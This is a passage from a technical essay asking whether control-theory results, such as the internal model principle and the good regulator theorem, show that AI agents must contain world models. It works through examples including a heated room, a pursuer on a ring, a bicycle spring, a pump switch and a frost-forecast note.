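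During training the weights change, so the state consists of the weights and the training algorithm's own variables, such as running averages of recent adjustments. The algorithm is the update rule, and its inputs are batches of examples. We could say that training is on target when no further batch would change the weights. If training ever reached that point, the weights would stay constant, so by the theorem they could model only something constant, such as the law that generated the examples. People hope training produces roughly this kind of model. But the theorem also requires each law to lead to a single final state, and two training runs that start from different random weights normally end with different weights. Most training also ends before the weights stop changing. The theorem is therefore more likely to apply to an agent in use than to its training.

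### Where the controller came from

For an agent in use, one can argue that learning makes no difference. No step in the proofs depends on how anyone found the controller. Sontag's version of the principle covers bacteria, whose controllers evolved. In a published model of *E. coli* that Sontag analyses, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the concentrations of unbound and bound receptors, $u$ is the concentration of the substance outside the cell, and $a_1, \dots, a_6$ are constants:

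$$x_1' = a_1 - a_2x_1 + a_3x_2 - a_4x_1u, \qquad x_2' = a_5 - a_6x_2 + a_4x_1u.$$

Neither equation looks like an integrator. But when we add them, the terms containing $u$ cancel, and the right-hand side that remains is the error $y$, which measures how far receptor activity is below its normal level:

$$(x_1 + x_2)' = y.$$

The total concentration of receptors is therefore an integrator, although nobody designed it and neither variable is an integrator on its own. Likewise, if an agent with fixed weights meets a theorem's conditions, it has the internal model, whether an engineer wrote its rule or training produced it.

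This argument is correct, but it does not show that training will produce a controller that meets the conditions. Suppose we train a controller for the heated room with the weather's effect fixed at $d = -10$ and the heater's strength at $b = 1$ in every episode. The constant signal $u = 10$ brings the error to zero without feedback or an integrator, so nothing in the training would favour an integrator.

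If the cold varies between episodes, the constant signal no longer works. Suppose training now adjusts the leak $\lambda$ in an otherwise good integrator:

$$x' = y - \lambda x, \qquad u = -x.$$

With a leak of $\lambda$, the room settles with an error of $\lambda d/(1+\lambda)$. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes $\lambda$ in proportion to how quickly the squared error falls as $\lambda$ changes. When $\lambda$ is near zero, each sufficiently small step removes about the same fraction of the remaining leak, so $\lambda$ gets ever closer to zero without reaching it. Training leads towards the internal model here, but the exact theorem doesn't apply at any stage.

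The theorems also do not determine which of several suitable controllers training will find. The pursuer on the ring waited whenever it was off target. A pursuer that moved two squares at a time until it caught up would also meet all four of Wonham's conditions and follow the same law once on target. Similarly, an agent with only a copy of the exosystem's law and an agent with a detailed simulation of its surroundings could both satisfy the theorem.

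### A wave of unknown frequency

An *adaptive* controller adjusts its own parameters as it runs, so that it can cope with a disturbance whose period nobody knew in advance. This seems to put it outside the theorems, because its update rule keeps changing. Control theorists get round the difficulty by counting the unknown parameters as part of the state. For a sine wave of unknown frequency $\omega$, the exosystem becomes

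$$\omega' = 0, \qquad w_1' = \omega w_2, \qquad w_2' = -\omega w_1.$$

This law is fixed and fully known, and the frequency is now one more unknown starting value. But the larger exosystem is nonlinear, because $\omega$ multiplies the other variables, so Francis and Wonham's theorem does not cover it. *A New Approach to Adaptive Nonlinear Regulation* (Delli Priscoli, Marconi and Isidori, 2006) treats every unknown constant this way, including those in the plant.

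An adaptive controller for the room could have the form

$$\theta' = y\,g(x), \qquad x_1' = \theta x_2 + y, \qquad x_2' = -\theta x_1, \qquad u = -kx_1,$$

where $\theta$ is its estimate of the frequency and $g$ is a rule for correcting the estimate. Whether it works depends on $g$. If it does, then once $y = 0$ the estimate stays constant, and the controller's three equations match those of the larger exosystem. We can therefore treat it as an ordinary fixed controller that models the frequency as well as the wave.

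Sontag's theorem applies to the larger exosystem because $\omega$ is constant and the wave keeps returning to its earlier values. So a system that meets the theorem's other conditions and adapts to waves of every frequency in some range must contain a part, driven only by the error, that can generate all those waves. Some adaptive controllers therefore need an internal model.

The controller does not need a separate estimate of the frequency. Let $\varphi$ be the wave that it has to produce. Since $\varphi'' = -\omega^2\varphi$ and $\varphi''' = -\omega^2\varphi'$, we can work out $\omega^2$ from the wave and its derivatives and use it to find the fourth derivative:

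$$\omega^2 = -\frac{\varphi\varphi'' + \varphi'\varphi'''}{\varphi^2 + \varphi'^2}, \qquad \varphi'''' = -\omega^2\varphi''.$$

Four variables, for $\varphi$ and its first three derivatives, are therefore enough to generate a wave of any frequency. *Robust design of nonlinear internal models without adaptation* (Isidori, Marconi and Praly, 2012) uses this kind of calculation in a controller with four variables for each wave. It assumes that the frequencies and amplitudes lie within known limits and that no amplitude is zero. The controller learns nothing in the usual sense, since its equations never change and no variable is reserved for the frequency. Yet it handles the same unknown waves as an adaptive controller, so whether we say a controller learns or merely has a state depends partly on how we write its equations.

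### A pursuer that learns a speed

The ring of 12 squares offers a case that we can check in full against Wonham's conditions. The target now moves $s$ squares at every step, and the pursuer does not know $s$. Let $i$ be the target's position, $j$ the pursuer's and $v$ the pursuer's stored guess at the speed. At each step, the pursuer adds the error $e = i - j$ to its guess and then moves by the error plus the new guess:

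$$v \to v + e, \qquad j \to j + e + (v + e),$$

counting round the ring as before.

Suppose the target is on square 3 with a speed of 5, and the pursuer is on square 7 with a guess of 1. The error is $-4$, which is the same as 8 on this ring. The guess becomes 9 and the pursuer moves to square 0, while the target moves to square 8. The error is 8 again, so the guess becomes 5 and both move to square 1, after which they stay together.

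The pursuer catches the target within two steps from any starting state. Once it is on target, its next state is $(j+v,\, v)$, which depends only on its present state, so error feedback holds. The exosystem has 144 states, one for each position and speed, and each is paired with a different pursuer state. All four conditions hold, so the theorem implies that this pursuer, which learns, contains a faithful copy of the target's law.

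But if the target alternates between moving one square and two, the pursuer always uses the previous speed and stays one square off. A pursuer that can store two alternating speeds could follow this target, but not a target that cycles through three speeds. Each pursuer can learn to follow only the targets that its state and update rule allow.

### Models identified from data

Serrani, Isidori and Marconi (2001) showed in *Semiglobal nonlinear output regulation with adaptive internal model* how to tune an internal model to unknown frequencies when the plant is nonlinear. They assumed a linear exosystem whose signals neither die out nor grow, and a *minimum-phase* plant, which roughly means that the rest of the plant settles by itself when the error is zero. Their paper prompted many similar designs.

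More recent designs treat adaptation as *system identification*, the statistical task of fitting a model of a system to measurements. *Approximate Nonlinear Regulation via Identification-Based Adaptive Internal Models* (Bin, Bernard and Marconi, 2019) presents a design in which an identifier repeatedly searches a set of models, chosen by the designer, for the one that best predicts the measured signals. The better the predictions, the smaller the bound on the final error, and the error goes to zero if the set contains a correct model.

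Bin and Marconi (2018), in *"Class-type" Identification-Based Internal Models in Multivariable Nonlinear Output Regulation*, connect prediction and regulation even more directly. The error in their controller is

$$e = \frac{\eta_d' - \psi(\eta, \theta)}{h_d\, g^d}.$$

Here $\eta$ lists the internal model's $d$ variables, $\eta_d'$ is the actual rate of change of the last one, and $\psi$ is the identified model's prediction of that rate, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The designer chooses the constant $h_d$ and the gain $g$. The regulation error is thus the prediction error multiplied by a constant, so better predictions reduce it. But, as with the thermostat, a higher gain also reduces it, even when the predictions are poor, so an agent can regulate well without predicting well. Isidori and colleagues prove an error bound that also shrinks as the gain rises, for a controller that allows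 for too few waves.

Control theorists have also reduced what the designer needs to specify. In *Data-Driven Nonlinear Regulation* (Harry, Guay and colleagues, 2025), the controller learns its internal model while it runs. It uses Gaussian process regression, which fits a flexible curve to data without a fixed formula. Under suitable conditions, the system settles into a bounded region that shrinks as the learned model becomes more accurate.

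Li and Weiss (2026), in *Adaptive Output Regulation of Linear Systems with Unknown Harmonic Exosystems*, present a controller that works even if the designer doesn't know how many waves there are. The controller filters its noisy error measurements and, over periods that double in length, searches their frequency spectrum for peaks. It then changes its number of variables to match. With probability one, the estimated number of waves eventually becomes correct and the estimated frequencies converge to the true ones. The average error goes to zero, and any remaining fluctuation is due to noise. But Li and Weiss assume that the designer knows the linear plant exactly and that the frequencies never change and lie within a known band.

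These results show that particular designs work, not that every successful learner must contain an internal model. Sontag's theorem comes closer to showing this, but it predates Wonham's remark and still requires the class of signals to be fixed in advance.

### The class of possible worlds

Bin and Marconi say that the designer must choose the set of models using prior knowledge of the signals, unless the models are "universal" and infinite-dimensional. Even a very short list of unknowns can require a large model. Suppose the cold is constant, but the heater's strength varies over the day as $b = 1 + \mu\sin\omega t$, where the designer knows $\omega$ but not $\mu$. To hold the error at zero, the controller must produce

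$$u = -\frac{d}{1 + \mu\sin\omega t}.$$

No linear internal model with finitely many variables can generate this signal for every $\mu$ in a range, even though $\mu$ is a single number. *Robust Output Regulation of Uncertain Linear Time-Varying Systems* shows that this problem is common when a plant changes over time. A nonlinear model with one extra variable for $\mu$ could generate all of these signals. But adding variables doesn't help if the plant may undergo arbitrary small continuous distortions, as in Bin, Astolfi and Marconi's counterexample, because no finite list of constants can describe them all.

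*Nonadaptive Learning in Robust Nonlinear Output Regulation* (Wang, Guay and Braatz, 2026) discusses a recent method that avoids both a parametric formula and restrictive assumptions about the exosystem. This weakens the objection that the designer must know the right formula in advance. But the problem is still output regulation, with outside signals that follow their own law.

For the checkout job, we could add constants for the version of the provider's interface, the shop's programming language and the names of its files. But nobody can list in advance everything that an open-ended agent will have to handle. Admitting every world that a computer program could generate would avoid the list, but the exosystem's state would then include the program. A controller that copied that state faithfully would need more states than any finite agent has.

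We could also train the agent first, see which situations it copes with, and define the class as those situations. If the other conditions held, the theorem would apply to that class. But we could not then use the theorem to predict that the agent models anything outside those situations.

In a language-model agent, training does much of what the designer does in these papers. It shapes the weights, which determine what regularities the agent can detect in its context. The context then provides evidence about which of those regularities hold in the current task. The control theorems describe what a successful controller contains once its states and update rule have been specified, so they do not imply that training will give an agent a broad range of possible models to choose from.

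## What counts as a model

Premise 3 of the argument about AI is that "model" means the same thing in the theorems as in the claim that AI agents contain world models. If the checkout agent met every condition discussed so far, the theorems would imply that it contains a model of something, but the shop's owner might still be unable to learn anything useful from that model.

### Five meanings of the word

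For Conant and Ashby, a regulator models a system if its response is a function of the system's state. Under the internal model principle, the controller must also follow the same dynamics as the exosystem when it is on target, with a different state for each exosystem state. Thobani points out that anything that meets this standard also meets Conant and Ashby's.

Virgo and colleagues define a model by the beliefs an observer can attribute to an agent. The observer assigns a belief about the world to each of the agent's internal states, and these beliefs must change as a careful reasoner's would when the agent acts and receives input. Compared with the control theorists' definition, this one adds uncertainty and a response to observations but drops the one-to-one match, so it is not simply stricter.

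One can also require the agent itself to use the model. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes between describing an organism's behaviour as if the organism had a predictive model and claiming that its internal organisation includes one, which requires evidence. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes the stronger kind of claim. It requires the internal model to track structure in its target, rather than just memorise it, in a way the agent can use to make predictions.

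The most demanding definition, which the survey *World Models* (2026) uses for AI, also requires a model to predict the effects of actions. An agent that forecasts the weather perfectly but can't predict how opening a window would change a room's temperature would not meet this definition.

The examples in the table concern an agent that keeps a web shop's pages fast despite a backup at 2 a.m.

| A model is ... | What this adds | Example |
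|---|---|---|
| a function of the system's state | (starting point) | The agent's setting depends only on whether the backup is running, or never changes |
| a one-to-one copy of the dynamics | the order of events, with no states merged | A counter in the agent follows the same daily cycle as the backup |
| beliefs that an observer can attribute | uncertainty and a response to input | After a slow page, an observer can read the agent's state as "the backup may be running" |
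| predictions that the agent uses | a role in the agent's own choices | The agent adds computing power at 1:55 because it expects the backup |
| answers to "what if I intervened?" | the effects of actions, including those not taken | The agent works out how slow the pages would be if it added no power |

People who apply the theorems to AI usually want a model that the agent uses. Often they also want it to cover interventions, as Pang and Sayama's company simulator would. But the theorems they cite establish only a function of the state or a copy of the dynamics.

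### A spring that copies the road

Thobani argues that the theorems define a model so loosely that they provide no evidence that agents need one. The argument runs:

1. A theorem can show that agents need internal models only if its definition of a model excludes things that plainly have none.
2. A bicycle's suspension spring meets the internal model principle's definition of a model of the terrain.
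3. The spring has no internal model of the terrain.

Therefore, the principle does not show that agents need internal models. Neither does Conant and Ashby's theorem, since its definition of a model is even weaker.

In this example, the exosystem is the ground under the front wheel. Its state consists of the height of the ground, $H$, and the change in height by the next step, $\Delta H$. The plant is the bicycle's frame, which is on target when it is not moving up or down. The controller is the spring, whose state consists of its length and how much that length is changing. Thobani assumes that the ground gradually levels out:

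$$H_{t+1} = H_t + \Delta H_t, \qquad \Delta H_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \Delta H_t/2 & \text{if } |\Delta H_t| \ge 0.1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the ground starts at a height of 0 cm and rises by 0.8 cm in the first step, its height goes through 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5 cm and then stays at 1.55 cm. If the spring starts at 20 cm long and shortens by half a centimetre for every centimetre the ground rises, its length goes through 19.6, 19.4, 19.3 and 19.25 cm and then stays at 19.225 cm.

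The states of the ground and the states of the spring match one-to-one. Since the ground follows a fixed law, each state of the spring determines the next. The error signal is the change in the force on the spring, which is zero exactly when the ground is level. Nothing therefore drives the spring to change while the bicycle is on target. Thobani concludes that the spring meets both the principle's assumptions and its definition of a model.

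Wonham's theorem strictly covers only the level stretch at the end, because the bicycle is off target while the ground is rising. On that stretch, the spring copies the law that the height stays the same. A real suspension spring carries the same weight on any level ground, so it would return to the same length whatever the height. The example therefore needs something whose length depends on the height, such as a spring held between the wheel and a level rail.

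Thobani gives two reasons why the spring is not a model. First, the match between spring and ground is a by-product of the ground pushing on the spring, and nothing uses it. Second, the spring can't run offline. If you lift the wheel, you can no longer learn anything about the road from the spring's length.

One could amend the principle to require that the exosystem not affect the controller at all while the system is on target. This would exclude the spring, but Thobani replies that a system can match its surroundings without continuing contact and still not be a model of them.

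### Clocks and a rock

Two accurate clocks in different towns match, so you could read either one to find out what the other shows now or will show in an hour, but stopping one would not affect the other. Ruffini's definition would also count some matches of this kind as models, because it requires only that knowing the regulator shortens the description of the world. A regulator that happened to contain the same long list of random numbers as its surroundings would qualify.

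Thobani's example is a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach, beyond the reach of later waves. A low first wave drags it to the seabed, where it stays. The rock's radioactivity serves as a clock. Suppose a wave arrives every hour, starting at hour 0. The wave is then high whenever the rock is on the beach at an even hour or on the seabed at an odd one, and low otherwise. If we sort the rock's states into these two groups, the rock alternates between them in step with the waves forever.

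Thobani thinks a person would need an infinitely long list of clock states to predict the waves from the rock, unless the states in each group had something else in common. In this example they do, because the hours in each group are all even or all odd for a given location. Someone who could read the clock could therefore forecast the waves, though the rock itself still doesn't use the match.

The clocks and the rock meet the principle's definition of a model, but they fail Wonham's internal stability condition, as the valve's 12-state counter did, because nothing corrects a mismatch. If someone moves the rock from the beach to the seabed, its grouped state will not match any later wave. These examples show that the definition is too permissive, but they do not show that the theorem applies to rocks. The spring is a better counterexample to the theorem because it recovers its match after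 a disturbance.

### Predictions that explain success

To fix this, Thobani would require that an agent use the variables in its model to predict variables in the world. The agent must also be able to exploit the match between them to succeed at some task. On this view, whether something is a model depends partly on who or what uses it.

The rock clearly fails this test, but the spring is a harder case. The spring shortens as the ground rises, which keeps the frame steadier, so the match between length and height helps explain the spring's success. The spring might pass if a usable match were enough, but it fails because no part of the bicycle uses its length as a prediction of the road ahead. The remedy, which Thobani offers only as an initial suggestion, therefore depends heavily on what makes a physical state a prediction.

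One test for a model is to cut off the input and see whether the internal state keeps changing in step with the world. Thobani thinks a model may also need this ability, though perhaps only to some degree. The spring fails this test, but the heating controller's 24-hour oscillator passes because it keeps swinging in time with the weather when its error input is zero. Its swing also sets the heating, which explains why the room stays at the right temperature. So there is a good case that some controllers covered by the internal model principle have models in Thobani's sense, even if each model is of a single wave. The triviality argument shows only that the principle's conditions do not guarantee a model.

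An agent can also succeed without a detailed model. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* describes the internal model of the roundworm *C. elegans* as a largely preset sequence of movements with a few decision points. This model contains more information about what to do next than about the world, but it is enough for the worm to thrive.

### What the theorems were meant to show

A defender of the theorems could reply that they were never meant to be about representation. "Model" would then be a technical term, like "work" in physics, and it would be unfair to criticise the theorems for not capturing its everyday meaning. Baltieri and colleagues give this reply some support by pointing out that a model in the control theorists' sense is a map between two systems, which exists in an outside designer's description of them and need not correspond to a mechanism in either. Wonham's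 description of the principle as only "primitive" intelligence also gives the reply some support.

But these researchers very likely had more in mind than arbitrary functions. Wonham quotes Craik on prediction, and Conant and Ashby apply their theorem to how the brain learns.

The reply does not help the argument about AI. If "model" is a technical term for a kind of match, Thobani's objection does not apply to the theorems, but premise 3 is false. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) take a similar view. They borrow Conant and Ashby's idea of defining a model by its structural match with the world, but doubt that the theorem is relevant to neural networks, because its premises are unlikely to hold in practice.

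### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Virgo and colleagues prove, under far fewer conditions, that every good regulator has a model, in a sense of "model" that involves beliefs. In their setup, an agent in internal state $x$ takes the action $r(x)$. The environment, in state $y$, responds to an action $a$ by moving to a new state $y'$ and sending the agent a sensor value $s$, according to a rule $e(y,a) = (y',s)$. The agent then moves to a new internal state, $u(x,s)$. The agent need not observe everything about the environment.

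The good set $G$ contains the acceptable pairs of agent state and environment state. A *regulating set* $R$ is a non-empty subset of $G$ that the system never leaves once inside. The agent counts as a good regulator if such a set exists. This requirement is weak, because the agent only has to keep the system in $G$ from some starting point and need not be able to bring it there from others.

For example, suppose a switch controls a pump that fills a water tank. The level rises by one unit an hour when the pump is on and falls by one when it is off. A sensor reports "high" if the new level is 3 or more and "low" if it is 1 or less, and otherwise stays silent. The switch turns the pump off at "high" and on at "low". Levels from 1 to 3 are good. If the pump is on at level 1, the system goes through

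$$(\text{on},1) \to (\text{on},2) \to (\text{off},3) \to (\text{off},2) \to (\text{on},1)$$

and repeats. These four pairs form a regulating set.

The *belief map* assigns to each agent state the environment states that can accompany it in the regulating set:

$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y) \in R\,\}.$$

Here $\psi(\text{on}) = \{1,2\}$ and $\psi(\text{off}) = \{2,3\}$. An observer can therefore read "on" as the belief that the level is 1 or 2.

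For this reading to make sense, the beliefs must change in a reasonable way. Someone who knows only that the environment's state is in a set $B$, takes action $a$ and then receives $s$ can infer that the new state is in

$$\text{update}(B,a,s) = \{\,y' : e(y,a) = (y',s) \text{ for some } y \in B\,\}.$$

The belief map is consistent if, for every $x$ and $s$,

$$\text{update}(\psi(x),\, r(x),\, s) \subseteq \psi(u(x,s)).$$

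The agent may forget information, but it may not rule out a state that the evidence allows. For example, if the pump is on and the switch's belief is that the level is 1 or 2, the level an hour later will be 2 or 3. If the sensor is then silent, the level must be 2. The switch stays on, and its belief remains "1 or 2", which includes the actual level. If the sensor instead reports "high", the level must be 3. The switch turns off, and its belief becomes "2 or 3", which also includes the actual level. In both cases, the exact level could be inferred, but the switch's belief only narrows it to two possibilities.

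This always works. If $(x,y)$ is in $R$, then the belief attributed to $x$ allows for $y$. The system cannot leave $R$, so the next pair is also in $R$, and the agent's new belief allows for the environment's new state, as consistency requires. Since $R$ is inside $G$, every state that the agent is said to think possible is also a good one. An observer can therefore describe any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, updating them, and acting so that, according to those beliefs, it stays on target. Conversely, any agent that fits this description is a good regulator.

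The theorem doesn't require error feedback, detectability, or an exosystem that the agent cannot affect. It is therefore much easier to apply to the checkout agent, which relies on test results and changes its own surroundings. Virgo and colleagues assume a deterministic world, but they expect the theorem to be straightforward to extend to worlds with several possible next states. The agent would still need a set of acceptable states that it never leaves.

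These weaker conditions have a drawback. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the belief map is just the regulating set in another form. To work out the switch's beliefs, we had to know how the tank fills and drains, and the switch contains no such information. Likewise, the shop's owner could not use the agent's "beliefs" to find out how the shop works, because the owner would already have to know how the shop responds to the agent to work those beliefs out.

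The beliefs also depend on the observer, who chooses which states count as good and which regulating set to use. The environment doesn't even have to be the real one, as long as the agent would succeed in it. Virgo and colleagues accept all this and see a model as part of a stance that an observer can take towards a system, though they hold that the patterns that make the stance possible are real.

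### The doorstop and the detective

A doorstop holding a door open has only one internal state, so an observer can attribute only one belief to it: that the environment is somewhere in the regulating set. This belief is consistent and never changes. By the theorem, the doorstop has a model of its environment, however complicated that environment is. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial because nothing about the doorstop varies with what happens around it.

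Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, who questions witnesses, looks for clues and rules out suspects until only the culprit remains. Each clue changes the detective's internal state, which affects where the detective looks next. The attributed beliefs would reflect what the detective actually knows about the case. The theorem applies equally to both, but the detective is "intertwined" with the environment, succeeding through complex feedback in both directions. They do not define "intertwined" precisely. The pump's switch falls between the two, with two beliefs and a sensor that moves it from one to the other.

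The model that Virgo and colleagues' theorem guarantees may be as trivial as the doorstop's, so they do not share Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers must build a model first.

We can attribute a rich set of beliefs to an agent without learning how it works. Li and colleagues describe a program that predicts every position in a game of noughts and crosses by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. Its predictions are perfect, but they think it is unhelpful to say that the program has a model of the game. Similarly, we could attribute the same beliefs to a detective who reasoned about a case and to one who followed a list with an entry for every possible sequence of clues.

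### Beliefs that ignore observations

Baltieri and colleagues use the same idea to connect control theory with Bayesian accounts of the mind, in which a brain revises its beliefs as evidence arrives. In control theory, a model is a map from states of the world to states of the controller. The researchers reverse this map, treating the set of all world states that map to a given controller state as the controller's belief when it is in that state. These beliefs specify which world states are possible without assigning them probabilities.

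The valve has to be open in odd hours and closed in even ones. When it is open, the belief is that the hour is 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11. An hour later the valve closes, and the belief changes to the even hours. This update is consistent, but it does not use any observation. Under error feedback, the controller observes only the error, which is always zero on target, so nothing it observes there can change its next belief.

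Control-theory models are therefore a special case of belief updating, in which the system ignores its inputs. The beliefs also cannot overlap, because each hour goes with only one position of the valve. The valve's beliefs rely on a simplified picture of the clock, in which any even hour could follow hour 3. The pump's switch falls outside this special case because its two beliefs overlap at level 2 and it needs input from the sensor to change at the right time.

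This result shows that the control theorists' and Bayesians' senses of "model" are formally related, which was not obvious. But it relies on interpreting the controller from outside, so it doesn't establish that the controller represents anything for its own use.

### A structured world model

To support the claim about AI, a definition has to refer to the agent's internal workings and include the effects of its actions. Li and colleagues provide part of such a definition. They say that a network contains a world model if a simple function can read a simplified state of the world from the network's activations and, to rule out trivial cases, no equally simple function can read that state from the network's input or output. They also ask whether the model has a causal effect on what the network does.

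The condition on the input matters because raw data can already represent the world. Floris Takens proved that $2n+1$ successive readings of a single quantity are generally enough to reconstruct the state of a system with $n$ variables. A network that only stored its recent readings could therefore appear to model the whole system. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions for future work.

From here on, an agent has a *structured world model* of certain variables, over a certain range of situations, if some internal part of it meets four conditions:

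1. *Variables.* A fixed, simple function can read the variables' current values, or the agent's uncertainty about them, from the part's state $z$. No equally simple function can read them from the agent's input.
2. *Dynamics.* For each action $a$ that the agent could take, including those it does not take, the part can compute approximately correct probabilities for the variables' next values $v'$:
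$$q(v' \mid z, a) \approx P(v' \mid h,\, \text{do}(a)).$$
Here $h$ is the history so far, and $\text{do}(a)$ means that the agent takes action $a$ whatever its policy would have chosen.
3. *Separation from goals.* The reading function and $q$ stay the same when the agent's goal changes.
4. *Use.* The agent chooses its actions with the help of these predictions, so altering $z$ or $q$ changes its choices in the way that the altered predictions would justify.

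For the checkout agent, the variables might include the number of half-completed orders and the payment provider in use. The model would have to predict what would happen to those orders if the agent switched providers at noon or at 3 a.m. It would have to make the same predictions whether the owner had asked for the fastest migration or the safest. If an engineer changed the predicted number of lost orders, the agent might choose a different time to switch.

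The definition mentions a range of situations because Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems have, at best, models that work only in some contexts. An *encoded model* is a weaker notion, meaning information about the world's dynamics that someone could compute from the agent's policy, wherever and however the agent stores it. Newer theorems recover encoded models, while researchers who experiment on trained networks look for the internal parts themselves.

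Wonham's theorem comes closest of those in this section to meeting the first two conditions. When the system is on target, the controller's state determines the exosystem's state and follows the same law. But the function that relates the two states need not be simple, and the law describes only things the agent cannot affect. Virgo and colleagues include actions, but the observer supplies the rule for what those actions do.

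None of these theorems shows that an agent can predict the results of actions it doesn't take, or that it uses such predictions to choose actions. They also don't show that a model is separate from the agent's goals, because each theorem assumes a single, fixed standard of success.

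## Theorems that start from many goals or many environments

An agent with a single goal can ignore anything that doesn't affect that goal. The manager with the reversible heating and cooling unit doesn't need a weather report, because the unit keeps the room at 20 degrees in any weather. But the report would matter if the manager might also have to decide whether to grit the car park. Newer theorems generalise this idea by showing what information an agent must have if it does well at many tasks or in many environments.

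### A note for the evening shift

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth gives the regulator its information in two stages. The regulator first receives data $X$ about a system $S$ and stores something in its memory, $M$. It then receives a second input, $Y$, which determines its task, and has to choose its response using only $M$ and $Y$.

Suppose a building's day manager reads a forecast for the coming night and leaves a note for the evening manager, who has not seen the forecast. The forecast comes from the radio, which gives a 30%, 60% or 90% chance of frost, or on some days from a newspaper, which gives a 30% chance. Gritting the car park is worth doing if the chance is above 45%, and draining the outdoor pipes only if it is above 75%. Each evening, the owner asks about one of these two jobs.

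If the owner only asked about gritting, the note could be "yes" or "no". But the owner may also ask about draining the pipes, and 60% justifies gritting but not draining, so the note has to distinguish 30%, 60% and 90%. It does not have to record whether a 30% figure came from the radio or the newspaper, so the shortest adequate note has three possible contents, one for each probability.

Wentworth proves this in general. The *posterior distribution*, $P(S \mid X)$, gives the probability of each state of the system in light of the data. Two pieces of data with the same posterior call for the same response to every task, so a memory that stores as little as possible treats them alike. If the tasks are varied enough, any two different posteriors call for different responses to at least one task, so the memory must distinguish them. Together, these give

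$$M(x) = M(x') \iff P(S \mid X = x) = P(S \mid X = x').$$

Unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, this result is about an internal part of the regulator. But it requires the regulator to be exactly optimal and its memory to hold no more information than the regulator needs. The checkout agent's context window fails the second condition, because it can hold whole files word for word. The weights are a better candidate for $M$. We could treat the training data as $X$ and a new prompt as $Y$, since the network no longer has the training data when the prompt arrives. Wentworth expects the theorem to apply to most architectures in this way, after some careful setup. However, training does not reach an exact optimum or remove all unnecessary information from the weights, and Wentworth does not prove a version for regulators that meet the conditions only approximately.

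The memory also need not state the probabilities themselves. The day manager could write "A", "B" or "C" for the three probabilities, if the evening manager knew what to do with each letter. A commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* points out that very different systems can lead to the same optimal memory, so recovering the posterior also requires knowing the regulator's strategy. In the example, even the strategy is not enough, because if the evening manager responds to "B" by gritting but not draining, we learn only that "B" means a probability between 45% and 75%. More tasks with different thresholds would narrow that range.

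Wentworth also proved a weaker result, without the memory, for regulators that maximise expected utility, but was unsure whether it held for Conant and Ashby's original aim of minimising entropy. Entropy is harder to handle because the best response to one forecast can depend on the responses to all the others. Harwood shows that the result does hold in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*. The regulator may see only part of the system, such as the first five bits of a ten-bit string. Harwood fixes the regulator's responses to every input except one and varies the remaining response. Mixing two responses that lead to different distributions of outcomes always produces more entropy than the better of the two alone. An optimal regulator without needless randomness therefore responds *as if* it had first worked out the posterior. Harwood emphasises that this describes the regulator's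 behaviour, not its internal structure.

### Goals with several steps

Wentworth's regulator summarises the state of a system without its responses changing that state, whereas the theorem of Richens and colleagues is about the effects of actions. Their environment has a finite set of states, and $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. They assume that these probabilities never change, that the agent always sees the current state, that it has at least two actions, and that it can reach any state from any other by some sequence of actions. The theorem involves no exosystem and no target to hold, so the agent may affect everything around it and never has to reach a steady state.

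A simple goal consists of a set of desired states or actions and a time limit, which may be "now", "at the next step" or "eventually". Richens and colleagues build longer goals by putting simple ones in sequence, and they call the number of simple goals in a sequence its *depth*. For example, an agent might have to charge a customer's card eventually and then see the payment go through at the next step. They also join sequences with "or", so that completing any one counts as success. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

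The agent's policy involves no randomness. Its failure rate, $\delta$, limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal $\psi$ of depth $n$ or less,

$$\Pr(\text{success} \mid \pi, \psi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} \Pr(\text{success} \mid \pi', \psi).$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, the agent must succeed at least 36% of the time at a goal where the best agent would succeed 40% of the time. The theorem doesn't require perfect success or assume anything about how the agent works or was trained.

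### Either-or questions

Suppose 70% of card payments go through, and we want to infer this rate from the agent's choices. We give the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. Both involve pressing a button and then charging ten cards. If it presses the green button, *at most* $k$ payments must go through. If it presses the blue button, *more than* $k$ must go through. The agent's first action commits it to one of the two.

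The number of successful payments follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a biased coin. The table shows the chances for different values of $k$, the choice of a perfect agent, and the choices open to an agent with $\delta = 0.5$.

| $k$ | At most $k$ succeed | More than $k$ succeed | Perfect agent | Agent with $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | blue | blue |
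| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | blue | either |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | green | either |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | green | green |

A perfect agent switches from blue to green at $k = 7$, which suggests a probability of about 7/10. An agent with $\delta = 0.1$ has to switch at the same point. With $\delta = 0.5$, an agent may first switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate is less precise, but an agent that switched at 3 would fail too often to meet the bound. We can reconstruct the whole table of transition probabilities from the agent's choices by repeating these questions for every combination of state, action and outcome.

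A question about ten payments has a depth of 21, with one step for the button and two for each payment. For a maximum depth of $n$, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.105 when $n = 51$ and 0.033 when $n = 501$. Even an agent that succeeds only a hundredth as often as the best one must encode accurate probabilities if it can handle long enough goals, though guaranteeing an error of at most 0.033 would require goals of depth 45,001.

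Richens and colleagues also state that for small $\delta$ and large $n$, the error is of order $\delta/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$. This seems to conflict with the first formula, which shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$ even for a perfect agent. Their appendix shows that the two limits come from different approximations. The first uses Chebyshev's inequality, which takes only the mean and variance into account and is therefore cautious. The second uses the fact that a binomial distribution with many trials is close to a normal one. For $N$ trials, it gives approximately

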